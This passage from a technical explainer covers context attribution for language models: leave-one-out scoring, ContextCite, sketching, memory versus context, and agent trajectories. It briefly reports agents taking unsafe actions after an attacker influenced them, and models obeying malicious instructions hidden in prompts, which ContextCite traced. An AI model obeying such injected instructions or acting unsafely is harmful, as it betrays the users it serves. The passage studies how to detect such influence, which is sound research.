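One way to speed up the leave-one-out calculation is to reuse earlier results. In most language models, the internal values for a token depend only on the tokens before it. If we delete the tenth passage, the values for the first nine stay the same, so we can reuse them. This saves about half the computation in theory, and made the calculation 1.6 times faster in practice.

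Another shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first, keep those with the highest scores, and score sentences only within them. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The shortcut can fail when two paragraphs contain the same fact, because both may score near zero and drop out. If only one drops out, the other becomes the only source of the fact, and the sentence stating it gets a high score that the exact method would not give it.

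A smaller model from the same family can also stand in for the large one. It only has to calculate how likely the large model's answer is with and without each passage. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and those from a model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also be used to shortlist passages for the large one to score.

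Together, these methods made the calculation more than 300 times faster, so scoring the passages took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether the fast scores identify the same important passages as the exact ones. This is the right test of an approximation, but it can't show whether the exact scores answer the user's question.

#### Random deletions

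ContextCite deletes many passages at once:

1. Delete each passage with probability 1/2 and calculate the probability p of the original answer.
2. Repeat this with, for example, 32 random selections.
3. Fit a lasso that predicts the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from which passages were present.
4. Use its coefficients as the scores.

This method is close to LIME with equal weights for all the altered copies. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, whereas exact leave-one-out scores would need 99 runs. The lasso can work with so few runs because most answers depend on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

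ContextCite's coefficients don't estimate leave-one-out scores, although people use both for the same purpose. In the example with two copies, the log odds are 3.89 with both passages, 3.48 with one and −2.20 with neither. Adding a passage raises the log odds by 0.42 if the other is present and by 5.67 if it isn't. Without the lasso's shrinkage, ContextCite would give each passage the average of these two increases, about 3.0, so it identifies both copies as contributing. But with six copies, only one random selection in 32, on average, leaves out all of the other five, so the method may give each copy little weight.

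A linear formula also can't describe copies accurately. In our example, it predicts a probability of 29% with neither passage, but the actual probability is 10%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the formula on a few random deletions that were not used to fit it.

They tested the method with two small language models on question answering and news summaries. Even with 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out scores at finding groups of up to five sentences whose deletion made the answer much less likely. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single most influential sentence, because that is what it measures, but other methods can beat its approximations, such as AttriBoT. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026), deleting AttriBoT's top passage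 lowered the answer's log-probability by 39 on one set of questions for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while deleting ContextCite's lowered it by 64. With a Qwen model of the same size, AttriBoT did better, with a drop of 100 compared with 62 for ContextCite.

#### Gradients and sketching

Liu et al. and Cohen-Wang et al. also tried gradients. They took the derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to the numbers that represent each token in the passage, and used the overall size of these derivatives as the passage's score. The score is never negative, so it can't show that a passage made the answer less likely. It was also less accurate than the methods based on deletion.

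Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, add the higher terms of the Taylor expansion, which a gradient leaves out. They give each passage a weight from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted) and multiply its influence on the model's attention by one minus that weight. At a weight of 1, the result is the same as deleting the passage while keeping the other tokens in their original positions. The algorithm then has four steps:

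1. Calculate the gradient with respect to all the weights, with every passage present.
2. Choose a random direction that changes all the weights together, and calculate how the gradient changes along it. This is a sketch, a random summary of the higher terms.
3. Repeat this with other directions. For each passage, average the resulting estimates after dropping the most extreme ones.
4. Delete the passages with the least certain estimates one at a time and calculate their scores exactly.

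To estimate every score to within an error ε, with a probability of 99%, the algorithm needs a number of evaluations proportional to

√(ln(1/ε)) / ε.

This number doesn't depend on how many passages there are. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kinds of calculation can do better by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation includes higher derivatives, so it takes longer than an ordinary run, and requires access to the model's weights.

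The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. The combined size of all the Taylor terms of order r must be at most α/4ʳ, where α doesn't grow with prompt length, so the limit shrinks by a factor of four with each order. Nobody has proved that language models meet this condition, and a prompt in which many passages interact strongly might violate it.

The constants are also large. With the values used in the proof, an error of α/16 at 99% confidence requires about 19,500 evaluations. The algorithm is therefore guaranteed to save evaluations only when there are more sources than this, which is possible if every token is a source but rare if the sources are paragraphs. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so the algorithm may need far fewer evaluations in practice.

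In a very small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, 12 short news items and asked what colour a new heat-sensitive coating turns. Only the seventh item contained the answer. They calculated its score exactly and estimated the scores of the other 11 with eight sketches, repeating this 128 times. The Taylor terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method. But the sketches estimated scores only for irrelevant items, so the experiment doesn't show how well they work for a relevant passage. Liaw and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 items in turn may be faster.

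### Passage or memory?

A model may also have learned a fact in training, in which case it can give the same answer without the passage, even if the prompt contains no copies of it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attribution scores can show if a claim came from the passages or the model's memory.

To find out where a claim came from, the researchers replaced a value, usually a year, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the model the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded cases where the answer contained neither value, and most of those where it contained both.

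In six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. All but the two smallest models added citations to these claims about as often as to the others. Substituting a false value is a kind of masking with that value as the baseline, and the choice of baseline again affects the result. For one model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

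Abbas and colleagues then calculated several scores for the labelled claims and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random claim from memory as more likely to come from memory than a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Range over six models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest leave-one-out score of any passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.61 |
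| Effect of removing the whole context, averaged over the answer | 0.619–0.751 | 0.70 |
| Effect of removing the whole context, at the disputed value only | 0.697–0.877 | 0.79 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.452–0.553 | 0.51 |

They ran ContextCite on one model, where it scored 0.507.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak leave-one-out result to redundant evidence. If we delete one passage, the model can take the same value from another passage or from memory, so the score is small whether or not the claim came from the deleted passage. Removing the whole context also removes any copies in the other passages, but this improved the result only to 0.70. Copies in the prompt are therefore probably only part of the problem.

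Much of the remaining improvement came from examining only the token that contains the disputed year, usually one of about a dozen in the sentence. The better method compares the model's probabilities for that token with and without the passages. If the model is already confident of the year without them, the claim is more likely to have come from memory. In practice, we don't know which token is in dispute. When Abbas and colleagues checked every number in an answer instead, the AUROC for one model fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

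Even the better method measures what a model could have recalled, which may not be what it used. One model could produce the original value without any context for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them. The AUROC fell to 0.651 on these 220 claims. If we flagged claims as coming from memory on this basis, more than half of the flags would be wrong for every model.

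The labels record what the model does when its memory and the passages disagree. When they agree, either may be enough to produce the answer, just as either of the two fires would have burned down the house on its own. There may then be no fact about whether the answer came from memory or the passages.

### Teaching a model the passages

Trinh and colleagues studied the same problem by controlling what the model had learned. They trained language models further on texts about cybersecurity. Before and after this training, they asked the models questions with six passages in the prompt, three from the training texts and three from texts not used in it, and compared the scores.

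The training changed which passages ranked highest. For the four methods tested, agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores also fell for the three methods that use the probability of the answer (AttriBoT, ContextCite and a related method, TracLLM). Scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

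The leave-one-out score measures what happens if we delete a passage. If the model has already learned the passage's content, deleting it matters less, and the score should fall. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because they think a passage that supports an answer should get credit whether or not the model has learned its content. Their view is reasonable if the score is meant to help a reader check the answer.

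They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For AttriBoT, they classified a passage as new to the model if its share of the total score was above average. This rule would fail even with perfect scores, because a new passage that is irrelevant to the question also gets a low score. The result shows that a low score can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one the model has already learned, but it doesn't show that the scores are inaccurate.

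Their criticism of the usual tests is stronger. These tests delete the highest-scoring passages, or random sets of passages, and measure how much the answer's probability changes. If the model can answer from memory, deleting a supporting passage has little effect in the test too, so the test can't show that the method missed that passage.

### Steps in an agent's work

Language models also work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as email or a file system. The sources are then the earlier steps, and the answer is the action we want to explain. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 records of such work. Language models helped label the step in each record that was the main cause of the final action, and people checked the labels.

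The table compares leave-one-out scores with incremental scores by how often the labelled cause got the highest score. Incremental scores are computed by revealing the steps in order and recording how much each one raises the log-probability of the action.

| Action | Cases | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the user's task | 409 | 37% | 62% |
| Doing something unsafe | 531 | 54% | 34% |
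| Refusing for safety reasons | 409 | 70% | 15% |
| All | 1,349 | 54% | 37% |

Leave-one-out did better overall but much worse when the cause was further back. For unsafe actions, it found 85% of the causes that came immediately before the action and 37% of earlier causes. For ordinary tasks, both methods found every immediately preceding cause, but these cases were easy because there was usually only one other step to choose from. In the remaining 292 cases, leave-one-out found the cause 12% of the time and the incremental method 47%.

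Redundancy probably explains much of this. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent, and the agent first looks up the landlord's account. A payment to that account is then likely even if we delete the user's request. The incremental method scores the request before the lookup has appeared, so it gives the request more credit. It uses only one of the orders that a Shapley value averages over.

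The results for intermediate steps fit this explanation. Leave-one-out was better at finding the steps through which an agent carried out an unsafe action, but in two of the three collections of records it was worse at finding the earlier steps through which an attacker had influenced the agent. Chen and colleagues tested only these two simple methods. They acknowledge that some records have more than one plausible explanation, although each is labelled with only one main cause.

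### What a score permits us to say

A high score means that the model would have been less likely to give this answer without the passage. Deleting a passage that scores 0.7 halves the answer's probability, and deleting one that scores 2.3 divides it by ten. A passage can score high even if it doesn't support the answer or the answer is false, so the score can help find harmful text as well as good evidence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a prompt and the model followed them, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

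A score of zero means only that deleting this passage alone leaves the answer about as likely as before. The passage may be irrelevant, another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may have learned the fact in training. To tell these apart, we can delete all the suspected copies together, then delete the whole context. If the answer is still likely, we can replace the fact in the passage with a false one and see whether the answer changes to match. These tests don't show which of two copies the model used. Yuan and colleagues make this point about masking either copy or both.

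**A negative score** means that the passage made the answer less likely. The passage may contradict the answer or distract the model from better evidence. In the bridge example, the official record was correct and had a negative score because it contradicted the model's wrong answer. We should therefore read a passage with a negative score before removing it from the prompt. If we know the correct answer, we can calculate the scores for that answer instead, and a negative score then means that the passage made the model's prediction worse.
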